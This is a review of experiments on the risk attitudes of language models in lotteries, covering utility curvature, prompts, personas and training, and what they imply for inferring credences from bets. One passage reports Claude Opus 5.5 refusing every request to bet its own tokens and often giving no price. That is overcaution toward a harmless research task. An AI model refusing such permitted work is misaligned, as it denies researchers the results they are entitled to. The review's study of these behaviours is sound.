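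Five of the nine models chose differently depending on who would benefit. When choosing for a person, Kimi K3 lowered its certainty equivalent from 9.60 to 7.76 tokens and Opus 5 from 9.10 to 7.98, which correspond to exponents of roughly 0.73 and 0.75. Telling the models that each token was worth $10 to that person lowered Gemini's certainty equivalent by another 0.67 tokens and left GPT-5.6 Sol's unchanged. But the prompt asked the models to estimate what the person would prefer, and most people are risk-averse, so a model with no risk aversion of its own could reasonably have chosen this way. This complicates inferring credences from bets, because a model advising a user may name a lower price than a model betting for itself, even if both think the event equally likely.

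The last set of tests put the gambles into thirteen realistic scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about an AI system's own resources or standing. Most models chose by expected value in nearly all of them, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. Models were most likely to be cautious in a scenario about a teachers' pension fund, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse. The risky fund would return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade with equal probability, and the safe fund offered a fixed rate that varied between trials. When Opus 5 turned down the risky fund, it often noted that it had the higher expected return. It argued that pension obligations are fixed, so a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them.

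This argument rests on the value of money to a pension fund and doesn't assume a dislike of risk as such. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that their tests did not separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values the outcomes. The clearest example is a scenario in which an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without review or take an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14, although the gamble's average is 45, and wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. If the model places no value on more autonomy, or would rather not have it, its choice is not evidence of its attitude to risk.

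Risk-neutral choices can differ depending on which quantity's expected value a model maximizes. In the pension scenario, the average of 12% and 2% is 7%, so a model that maximizes expected annual return should switch to the safe fund when it offers 7%. But over ten years, a dollar in the risky fund grows to $3.11 or $1.22, an average of about $2.16, which is about what a steady 8% would produce. A model that maximizes expected final wealth should therefore switch only at about 8%. GPT-5.6 sometimes calculated expected final wealth.

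Claude Opus 5.5 often gave no price. It refused every request to play for its own tokens. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their comparisons.

### Why newer models are closer to neutral

Older models could have missed the expected-value choice because they couldn't do the arithmetic. The early OpenAI results seem to fit this explanation, since those models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason in writing or see all the sure amounts together. To test this more widely, Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. They had two language models from other developers classify the written reasoning behind all 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value, and behind a sample of the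 choices that maximized expected value.

When they chose against expected value, all models except the older GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and the newer GPT-5.6 had written down an expected value in at least 93% of cases. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's deviations, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. More often, the scenario's story led the model to choose against the expected value it had calculated. This happened in a larger share of choices for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 than for their successors.

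The newer models wrote less about the scenario even when both generations made the same choice. Among GPT replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. GPT-4o was the most cautious of the older models across all the tests, though nearly neutral in a personality experiment discussed later. So the change seems to be mostly in how the models use the expected value once they have it. Written reasoning is weak evidence for this, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its choice.

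This also helps explain why the newer models respond so little to wording, since a calculation gives the same result however the question is phrased. But consistency alone doesn't establish risk neutrality, because a model could be just as consistent by following some other fixed rule. In scenarios where a bad result would trigger a definite consequence, such as the closing of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, models chose cautiously under every rewording. Where the scenario left the right aim open, their choices shifted more, sometimes mainly because the experimenter had added that the goal was to maximize some quantity (see the next section).

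### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people with an agent that always maximizes expected payoff. It used three pairs of gambles: 5,000 with probability 0.8 against a sure 3,500; 100 with probability 0.33 against 96 with probability 0.34; and 7 with probability 0.1 against 4 with probability 0.2. Each pair also appeared as losses.

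The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their developers trained to reason at length, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the maximizing agent. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5 and often changed their choice when the experimenters swapped the options or recast gains as losses. The human participants had a correlation of only 0.14, but the gambles resembled ones known to lead people away from maximizing expected value. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the groups. For instance, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved much more like the maximizing agent than the ordinary version did.

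An agent can match the risk-neutral choice on all three pairs with quite different utility curves. If it weights probabilities correctly and has a power utility function, any exponent between about 0.73 and 1.24 gives those choices. With a credence of 0.5, an agent at the lower end would price a 100-point ticket at 39, and one at the upper end would price it at 57. The curves that Ge and colleagues fitted are also imprecise. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, their best estimate of the exponent was 0.87, yet the confidence interval ran from 1.28 to 1.35, presumably because very different curves fitted its choices almost equally well. They advise against treating these parameters as precise. The groups differed more clearly in how consistently a model chose the option that the fitted curve favoured.

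Another version of the experiment replaced the stated odds with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, so the models had to estimate the odds themselves. All the frontier models moved away from expected-value choices. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but large for the conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models, which had done well with stated odds, also shifted sharply. Human participants moved towards expected value instead. Estimating a frequency from a list is much easier than judging whether a bridge will open on time, yet it was enough to make many models less risk-neutral.

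Asking for a one-sentence justification brought most models closer to the maximizing agent, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved conversational models back away from it. Ge and colleagues didn't control whether models explained their choices before or after making them, so some explanations may have come too late to affect the choice.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, removed written reasoning altogether. They made twelve models choose between two investment portfolios by producing a single token, here meaning one unit of text, the letter A or B. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

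μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β is zero for a risk-neutral chooser and positive for a risk-averse one.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. The estimates imply that Qwen3-8B would be indifferent between a sure return of about 7% and a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. For GPT-4o, the equivalent sure return is about 3%, and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B would prefer a sure return of zero to the portfolio. These are extrapolations, since the menus included no riskless option, but they show how much the price a model puts on a risky asset could depend on which company built the model.

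The results fit a habit of financial prudence at least as well as a failure of arithmetic, even though the models lacked room to calculate. The prompt gave the expected returns, so a risk-neutral model only had to pick the larger number. The subject was also investment, where even GPT-5.6 Sol departs from expected value when it can reason in writing. The twelve models were all older than the strongest ones in the Rethink Priorities tests.

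Labels also biased the single-token choices. When offered two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one of the labels. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by presenting every menu in both orders. Without this correction, the labels may decide choices near the point of indifference, which is where a certainty equivalent is read.

### What a neutral default shows about credence

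For a recent model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, utility curvature probably distorts a bet over a few tokens very little. If the utility exponent is between 0.87 and 1, a price of 45 for a 100-point ticket implies a credence between 0.45 and 0.50, which is accurate enough for many purposes. The experimenter should keep the stakes small, avoid investment stories and tell the model that it is choosing for itself. The same price from Opus 5 or GLM-5.2 is much harder to interpret.

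Because the prompt supplies the probabilities in these lotteries, they provide no evidence that the model has a credence, and they don't show how it will act on a risk it has estimated itself. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, six models reported how dangerous situations seemed in drone navigation, hospital triage and investment, then chose what to do. They showed different levels of caution at similar reported risk. Five of the models ranked in nearly the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The tasks can't show which models were too cautious, because they had no stated payoffs to set a risk-neutral threshold.

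A neutral default also makes an instruction hard to test. GPT-5.6 Sol already chooses neutrally in the 20-token game, so if it still does after being told to "maximize expected value", the instruction may have had no effect. A useful test needs a model or setting where the default choices are cautious, such as GPT-4.1, Opus 5 choosing for a person, or almost any of these models choosing for a pension fund.

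## Instructions to maximize expected value in lotteries with stated probabilities

The experiments below prompt models to be cautious or bold, to think like a rational investor, or to maximize some quantity, and one team also trained models to follow a chosen utility curve. None of the experiments gives a cautious model the same lotteries with and without an instruction to be risk-neutral. Prompts can clearly change a model's choices a lot, but there is much less evidence that a prompt can make a model risk-neutral without overshooting.

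### Prompts, examples and training

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared three ways of changing a model's attitude to risk: describing the attitude in a prompt, showing the model examples of choices, and training it further. They tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: two base models, trained only to continue text, two versions tuned to follow instructions, a mathematics model, and a model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

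Wang and colleagues wrote fifteen prompts. Five ask for an answer without mentioning risk. Five call for caution, for instance by casting the model as a "cautious, risk-averse investor planning for retirement", and five call for boldness, with characters such as "a young, aggressive trader". None describes a risk-neutral character. Each model answered a 13-item personal-finance questionnaire that measures risk tolerance. A score of 18 or less counts as low, 23 to 28 as average, and 33 or more as high. The last column of the table gives each model's score when the prompt didn't mention risk, after the model had been trained to imitate a strongly risk-seeking agent.

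| Model | No mention of risk | Cautious prompts | Bold prompts | After risk-seeking training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 28.6 |

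The instruction-tuned models responded most. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct covered almost 29 points between the cautious and bold prompts, and the mathematics model only about 8.

Wang and colleagues describe the models as risk-neutral when the prompt doesn't mention risk, because all six scored as average. But an average score on this questionnaire isn't risk-neutral. In one item, a game-show contestant chooses among $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. The expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so a risk-neutral agent, or a model that obeyed an instruction to maximize expected value, would take the last option and get the top score for risk-taking.

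Wang and colleagues generated two sets of 10,000 lottery questions. Each question offers a choice between two gambles, each with two possible payoffs. For each gamble, they drew an expected value between 100 and 1,000, a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 for the larger payoff, and a smaller payoff of up to 80% of the expected value. These three values determine the larger payoff. For example, a gamble with an expected value of 500, a probability of 0.5 and a smaller payoff of 200 must have a larger payoff of 800. In one set, the two gambles in each question have the same expected value and differ only in how widely their payoffs spread. In the other, they drew the two gambles independently.

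They first let the models choose without any instruction about risk and fitted utility curves to the choices, allowing for noise much as Holt and Laury did. The curves included a straight line, the power curve, several others from finance, and the curve from prospect theory, in which losses count for more than equal gains.

On the second set of lotteries, the best curve for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted 94% of its choices on new questions. The best curve for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 predicted only 60%, where guessing would get 50%. A model that chooses this erratically has no stable curve that an instruction could straighten. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure was 83%, with a power curve whose exponent is about 0.44. An agent with that curve and a credence of 0.5 that a ticket will pay 100 points would sell the ticket for 20.

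Even that figure is doubtful. Wang and colleagues fitted the power utility function in two forms, x^α and (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ). When γ is below 1 and α = 1 − γ, both forms rank every pair of gambles identically. Yet one predicted 83% of the model's choices and the other 71%, so the difference must come from the fitting procedure. They also omit linear utility from their accuracy tables, so readers can't see how well risk neutrality would have predicted each model's choices.

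Wang and colleagues generated choices from a target utility curve, put up to 40 of them in the prompt, and asked the models to follow the "risk attitude" in these examples. Adding more examples did not make any of the models better at choosing as the target would on new questions.

Training worked much better. They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to output the target's choice, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to rate the target's choice as more likely than the alternative. None of their six targets was risk-neutral. The one they describe as slightly risk-averse has a power exponent of 0.29, which would give a price of 9 for the 100-point ticket at a credence of 0.5. The closest to a straight line was

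u(x) = (1 − e^(−0.1x/250)) / 0.1,

which values an even chance of 500 or nothing at about 238 instead of 250.

After DPO, the six models matched that target on 88% to 96% of new questions. The target's own choices include some noise, so even the exact curve would have matched only 99%. With supervised fine-tuning, the range was 58% to 97%. When Wang and colleagues offered four gambles instead of two, the models trained with DPO on this target matched it 76% to 90% of the time, while guessing would have matched it 25% of the time. So training can probably give a small model a nearly straight curve for lotteries of this kind. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because in many of the pairs a neutral agent and a mildly cautious one would prefer the same gamble.

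Wang and colleagues conclude that training is the most stable and effective method, which seems right for matching a particular curve. But they report the cautious and bold prompts only on the questionnaire, where they had much larger effects than training. Risk-seeking training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's questionnaire score from 22.7 to 28.1, while the bold prompts raised it to 44.6. The prompts that failed on the lotteries asked models to infer an attitude from a list of choices, which is harder than reading it in a sentence, so their failure doesn't imply that "maximize expected value" would fail too.

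### Telling a model to be rational

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction, placed before each question, that asked the model to regard itself as a rational investor who decides by expected utility. They tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the newest from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The questions came from sixteen classic experiments on human bias, six about preferences and ten about beliefs.

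Without the instruction, the larger models mostly answered the questions about beliefs correctly but often gave the typical human answer to the questions about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human answer most of the time on five of the six preference questions. The instruction made answers to both kinds of question more rational, although Bini and colleagues call the improvement "economically modest". Adding further useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases.

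An agent can be rational in the sense of maximizing expected utility without being risk-neutral, because its utility curve can have any shape. In one question, a participant is given $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In a second question, the participant is given $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both questions, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first question and gamble in the second. A utility curve over final amounts can explain that pattern only if the person is indifferent between the two options.

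A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the sure option and the gamble, so it could give any combination of answers. Bini and colleagues count only choosing the sure option both times as rational, and they would classify an agent that chose the gamble both times as neither rational nor human-like. Their measure therefore can't show how close the instruction brought the models to risk neutrality, and a model that became perfectly risk-neutral might score no better than before.

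### Telling a model what to maximize

A more concrete instruction specifies a quantity to maximize. Mikaelson and colleagues added the sentence "YOUR goal is to maximize YOUR Tokens" to two of the rewrites of their 20-token game. None of their wordings mentions risk neutrality, and this one comes closest to an instruction about risk.

The sentence could have little effect on models that already chose neutrally. Mikaelson and colleagues found a shift of about 0.9 tokens for Claude Opus 5, but that figure covers all the rewrites together, so the effect of this sentence can't be determined from it.

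The sentence is also ambiguous, because a model can't maximize the number of tokens when that number depends on a coin flip. It could maximize the average number, or it could pursue the largest possible total, in which case it would take the gamble even over a guaranteed 15 tokens. An instruction to be risk-neutral has to mention the average or the expected value.

The effect was easier to see in realistic scenarios. In one, the model is the chief agricultural adviser to a region in drought and must choose between a crop that yields 4 tonnes of grain per hectare and one with an even chance of yielding 7 tonnes or 1. Mikaelson and colleagues found that for some scenarios, including agricultural policy, most of the variation between wordings came from whether they included "your goal is to maximize X".

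They also built three scenarios of this type, in which a bad result means only getting less of something. Across all the rewordings, the certainty equivalent shifted by 15% to 24% of the distance between the gamble's worst and best payoffs. For the crop gamble, that would be 0.9 to 1.4 tonnes. These figures cover every rewording, so they don't show how much of the shift came from the stated goal or how close to risk-neutral the models ended up.

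Their tentative explanation is that these scenarios leave it unclear whether the model should maximize the quantity or hold back for some unstated reason, so the model has to choose afresh on each run, and stating a goal can settle the choice. In scenarios where a bad result would close a bridge or lead to a bank being seized, the same rewordings shifted choices by only 1% to 6%. If this explanation is right, an instruction about risk will have the most effect when the prompt leaves the model's aim unclear, and the least when the scenario already gives it a reason for caution.

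The quantity a prompt tells a model to maximize matters as much as the word "maximize". In the pension scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a gamble with an expected return of 7% a year and took a sure 5.5%. It wrote that the objective was the teachers' overall well-being, that extra money adds less to well-being once people can meet their basic needs, and that the sure return therefore had the higher expected utility. If this explanation is accurate, the model was maximizing expected well-being rather than expected money, and an instruction to "maximize expected utility" would give it no reason to choose differently. To make utility linear in money, the prompt would have to tell the model to maximize expected dollars, or that each dollar is worth as much as the last.

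A prompt that gives a model both a cautious role and a risk-neutral attitude may also leave it to choose between them. In the same scenario, Opus 5 wrote that a risk-neutral investor with many independent bets might reasonably take the gamble, but that someone responsible for teachers' savings should not. It identified the risk-neutral choice but rejected it because of its assigned role.

### Computing an expected value and choosing by it

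A model can fail an expected-value test because it can't do the arithmetic or because it doesn't base its choice on the result. STEER, a 2024 benchmark of economic rationality in language models, tested basic skills such as arithmetic and probability separately from choices under uncertainty.

As the previous section described, Mikaelson and colleagues found that most models wrote down the expected value and then chose against it, and that frontier models grew cautious at high stakes even when the prompt supplied the expected value. So the instruction has to tell the model to choose the option with the higher expected value, because asking for the calculation or supplying its result isn't enough.

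*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) covers the opposite case, in which expected value gives no guidance. The options were a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, all worth 0.5 points on average. Payne put them into stories about business, sport and military crises and gave them to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3. The models' choices depended heavily on the story. When they played a coach whose team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, they chose the riskiest option 86% of the time. When the game was tied, they chose the safe option 89% of the time.

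OpenAI's o3 worked out the expected values in about 85% of the military scenarios. The three options had equal expected value, so an agent that maximizes expected points could choose any of them, and the results don't support Payne's conclusion that the story overrode the mathematics. The coach also has a good reason to value points unequally, since losing by 14 is no better than losing by 15.

Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problem in mathematical notation. In a typical answer, o3 assumed a linear value function, described the decision maker as risk-neutral, and found that all three options were worth 0.5. o3 said it was indifferent in all 200 trials, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When Payne required a single choice, the models took the sure option in all 399 valid answers.

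Payne interprets this result as aversion to variance. In one typical answer, however, o3 called the sure option a natural tie-breaker. If o3 was only breaking a tie, its utility curve is still straight. Options with equal expected values can't distinguish these explanations, but a sure amount slightly below 0.5 could. A risk-neutral agent that prefers certainty only in a tie would choose a gamble over a sure 0.49 points. An agent with a power exponent of 0.87 would prefer the sure amount to a 50% chance of 1 point until the sure amount fell to about 0.45.

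The same problem affects the first of Wang and colleagues' two sets of lotteries, in which both gambles always have the same expected value. A model that maximized expected value and broke every tie towards the steadier gamble would look extremely risk-averse on all 10,000 questions, although they describe this set as isolating pure risk preference. When an experimenter infers a credence from a price, a tie-breaking habit matters much less than a curve, because it shifts the price by at most one step on the list of sure amounts. Smaller steps reduce this error.

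### A game worth any price

The St. Petersburg game is the hardest test of an instruction to be risk-neutral. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2^n and wins 2^n dollars, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. Because the number of tosses has no limit, the expected value is infinite, and a risk-neutral player should pay any price to play.

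In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. They ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. At the higher temperature, 26 models gave a finite answer, with a median of $10. At the lower temperature, 25 did, with a median of $20.

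These bids look cautious, but even a very slight curve produces a finite price. With the utility function x^a and a below 1, let r = 2^(a−1). The expected utility of the game is then r + r² + r³ + …, which equals r/(1 − r), so the certainty equivalent is

(r / (1 − r))^(1/a).

This gives $10 for an exponent of about 0.78 and $20 for about 0.91. Even an agent with an exponent of 0.99, which nobody could distinguish from a risk-neutral one in a 20-token game, would value the St. Petersburg game at only about $151. A finite bid rules out exact risk neutrality under the stated rules, but it gives little information about how far the model is from neutral.

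Huang and colleagues' variants suggest that the bids don't come from a utility curve. One variant limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its expected value $21. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models bid that amount. At least eleven models must therefore have offered $10 or less for the unlimited game and about $21 for the limited one. No agent that prefers more money to less should do this, since the unlimited game never pays less than the limited one. The models seem to calculate the expected value and bid it when it is finite, and to give some other answer, perhaps a typical human one, when it is infinite.

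Stating a budget also changed the bids. When the prompt gave the model either $100 or $10,000 to spend, 13 of the 28 models bid nearly all of it, as a risk-neutral player would, without any instruction about risk. Given $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed price, about half the models bid $100 per play, the most they could afford. Testing an instruction with this game would require stating the same budget with and without the instruction, because otherwise a change in the bid might reflect only the new number in the prompt.

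Even when the odds are fully stated, the expected value of the St. Petersburg game depends on how much the player thinks the house can pay, because nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the most the house can pay is 2^K dollars, the expected value is K + 1 dollars. A risk-neutral player who thinks the house can pay about $1 million should bid $21, and one who thinks it can pay about $1 billion should bid $31. A bid of $10 fits a risk-neutral player who expects to receive at most $512. A model instructed to maximize expected value might still doubt that the house can pay, and its low bid would then look like a failure to follow the instruction.

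### Changes that lotteries don't reveal

An ordinary lottery can't show whether an instruction also makes a model more optimistic, because the prompt fixes the odds. There is some evidence that instructions can change a model's beliefs. Bini and colleagues used a prompt about how to make decisions, but it also changed answers to the questions about beliefs, two of which ask for a probability estimate. The answers became more rational, which helps if the aim is a better adviser. But an experimenter who uses an instruction to uncover a model's credence wants the credence the model would have had without the instruction.

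Training can have a similar effect. After training Qwen2.5-7B on lottery choices, Wang and colleagues asked the model how likely it would be to do things such as bet a day's income on a horse race or drive without a seatbelt, and how risky it considered each one. The version trained to be most risk-seeking reported the greatest willingness to take financial risks and rated the activities least risky, although the lotteries gave it no information about them. These ratings mix the chance of harm with its severity, and the differences outside finance were fairly small. If an instruction in a prompt worked the same way, a model might bet more on a bridge opening on time partly because it now considered a delay less likely.

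## Personas and their effect on measured risk attitude

An instruction such as "maximize expected value" gives the model a rule, and in a lottery with stated probabilities, arithmetic shows whether the model followed it. A persona prompt such as "You are a retired schoolteacher" gives no rule, so the model has to infer how such a person would choose, and there is no right answer to check its choice against. The persona may also change things the experimenter meant to hold constant, since a schoolteacher has savings, obligations and opinions as well as an attitude to risk.

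A persona helps an experimenter infer a model's credences from its bets only if the model, while playing the persona, values gambles at their expected payoff and keeps its own credences. Researchers have mostly tested other kinds of persona, but their results show how precisely a description can set a risk attitude, and a few are also relevant to credences.

### Characters described without mentioning risk

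In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley and colleagues (2025) told the model to respond in a way that matched a description based on the Big Five personality traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They set the level of each trait by choosing between opposite adjectives and adding words such as "extremely" or "a bit". The description for low conscientiousness began "I'm very unsure, very messy, very irresponsible" and continued with seven similar adjectives.

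They then asked GPT-4o for the smallest sure amount it would accept instead of each gamble, and fitted the value curve of prospect theory to its answers. The curve treats gains and losses separately:

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss.

Here α has the same role as the exponent a used so far, and a λ above 1 means a loss counts for more than an equal gain.

With no persona, GPT-4o was almost exactly risk-neutral on 56 classic gambles. It priced an even chance of $100 at $50 and a 5% chance at $5. The median prices from 25 graduate students had been $36 and $14. But the prompt told the model to think step by step and name a price, so it may have just computed the expected value. When Mikaelson and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between gambles and sure amounts, it was the most cautious of the older models.

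The table shows how strongly the level of each trait correlated with the fitted values for GPT-4o.

| Trait | Loss aversion (λ) | Exponent for gains (α) | Exponent for losses (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.55 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Extraversion | −0.46 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Agreeableness | −0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.37 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

Openness had the clearest effect on the curve for gains. The exponent rose by 0.039 per level, or about 0.3 from level 1 to level 9. Since it never exceeded 1, the least open character would have an exponent of roughly 0.7 or lower. That character would sell a ticket it thought had a 50% chance of paying 100 points for 37 points or less.

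This result is surprising, because the adjectives for extraversion run from "timid" to "adventurous and daring", while those for openness don't directly refer to risk. But the low end of openness includes "unintelligent" and "unanalytical". A model playing an extremely unanalytical character may misjudge the value of a gamble because it is imitating someone who can't calculate it. If so, part of the openness effect doesn't reflect a dislike of risk.

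Hartley and colleagues also report that no persona made GPT-4o risk-seeking over gains or risk-averse over losses. They conclude that personality prompts are not enough to produce a chosen risk profile.

The same prompts had a different effect on the older GPT-4-Turbo, whose exponent for gains fell by 0.096 per level of openness. Risk-taking rose with openness within the low levels and within the high levels, but not where the adjectives switched to their opposites. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have treated "very" as a matter of degree without placing "socially conservative" and "socially progressive" on one scale. A persona tuned on one model therefore may not work on another.

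All five traits shifted loss aversion, which matters for bets that can lose points. Take Smolin and Wilder's bet, which either gains r points or loses one. If the curves for gains and losses are both straight, the agent bets when

p > λ/(r + λ).

With r = 2, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.53 if λ = 2.25, the median that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for their human subjects. So a persona could leave the curve for gains straight and still distort the credence inferred from such a bet. Bets that pay either something or nothing avoid this problem, as long as the model doesn't regard missing a prize as a loss.

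### Characters modelled on ordinary people

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, descriptions of 400 invented people, half men and half women, with jobs, hobbies and political views. Llama classified 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving. When asked to invest $10 as each person, it put an average of $6.33 into shares for the men and $5.11 for the women.

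The difference disappeared in lotteries. Llama's fitted exponent for gains was 1.218 for the men and 1.219 for the women, and OLMo's was 1.005 for both. The models could describe a character's attitude to risk, but their lottery choices did not reflect it.

The method may have hidden some differences, however. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the gamble pays $200 with probability 0.3 and $100 otherwise. Its expected value is $130, and the nearest sure amounts on either side are about $126 and $141. By my calculation, anyone with a power utility function whose exponent is between about 0.45 and 2.4 would switch at the same place on that list. The prompt also stated the expected value, which gives a model an easy answer whatever character it is playing.

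Liu and colleagues then trained both models to prefer statements that fitted a character's risk label, such as a risk-seeker's remark that risky bets feel thrilling. Llama's exponent for gains changed by less than 0.01 for all four types of test character, though its loss aversion changed by roughly 0.2. Wang and colleagues had much more success training models on choices, so training on what a character would say about risk seems to work much less well than training on what the character would choose.

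In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of 1,307 survey respondents, and asked the models to answer the lottery questions those people had answered. The table gives the estimated risk aversion on Holt and Laury's scale, where 0 is risk-neutral and r = 1 − a.

| City | Respondents | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
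|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Both models were risk-averse in every city, and in all but one case more so than the respondents. The prompt combined a persona with a mild instruction to pay particular attention to differences in expected value, but this did not make the models risk-neutral. Translating the prompt into Chinese raised GPT-4o's figure for Nanjing from 0.36 to 0.95.

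An ordinary human persona may well make the model cautious, since most people are risk-averse and the model was predicting what they would do. But comparing these figures with Hartley and colleagues' risk-neutral result for GPT-4o doesn't establish this. Song and colleagues ran no version without a persona, and they asked for a choice with no written reasoning, which could also have made the model more cautious.

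### Characters whose prompts mention risk

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) reports the largest differences between personas. GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines that doubled a winning bet. In each round it chose whether to bet or stop, and it wasn't told the odds. One machine paid out half the time, one 35% of the time, and the third paid out more often after losses. The model played as a rich character with $10,000, a middle-income one with $500 or a poor one with $50, for at most 50 rounds per session.

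| Character | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Average risk score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | 18 |
| Middle-income | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | 40 |
| Poor | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | 63 |

Every session with the middle-income or poor character lasted longer than any session with the rich one. Dubedy interprets this as the pattern prospect theory predicts, in which poor people gamble to escape a loss, and stresses that nobody instructed the model to follow it.

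Because the prompts state goals, simple compliance more likely explains much of the effect. Playing a slot machine is an unnecessary risk, and a model told to avoid unnecessary risk stopped almost at once. A model told to take risks kept playing, in most sessions up to the limit. Dubedy replies that the prompts don't specify how long to play, or tell the poor character to label its strategy "risk-seeking" in about 85% of rounds. But a model told to "take calculated risks" still has to decide how long to play and how to label its strategy, and an obedient model would probably make these choices.

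The goal changed whenever the balance did, so the design can't show how much wealth contributed. Swapping the rich and poor characters' goals would separate the effects of wealth and goal. Dubedy acknowledges that the 200-fold difference in starting balances is a confound.

Naming a risk attitude clearly pushes a model strongly in that direction, as the cautious and bold characters in Wang and colleagues' questionnaire also suggest, but it gives much less control over how far the model moves. The model could have labelled its strategy "risk-neutral", yet as the rich or middle-income character it called itself risk-averse in nearly every round, even though the middle-income prompt called only for "managing risk".

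### How closely choices follow the intended character

An experimenter needs a numerical target to check whether a persona produced the intended attitude. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) built such a test for social preferences in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They combined weights on money, equality between two players and the environment with a number for how much a player cares about the partner's money. They described 24 of these combinations in ordinary words and gave the descriptions to three open models with about 30 billion parameters, which played three games about contributing to a common good or sharing a resource.

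Working back from choices to weights requires an account of mistakes. A small contribution might come from selfishness, or from a failure to think beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the weights together with five features of the decision process, including how reliably the model picks the action it values more and how often it looks only one step ahead. One of the five is a lapse rate ε, the chance that the model picks at random. With n actions available, the probability of a given action is

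(1 − ε) × (probability from the weights and the other features) + ε/n.

A lapse rate would also help in modeling choices between bets. Holt and Laury's noise term makes costly mistakes rare, but a language model that chooses at random 10% of the time between two options will pick the worse one at least 5% of the time, however much worse it is.

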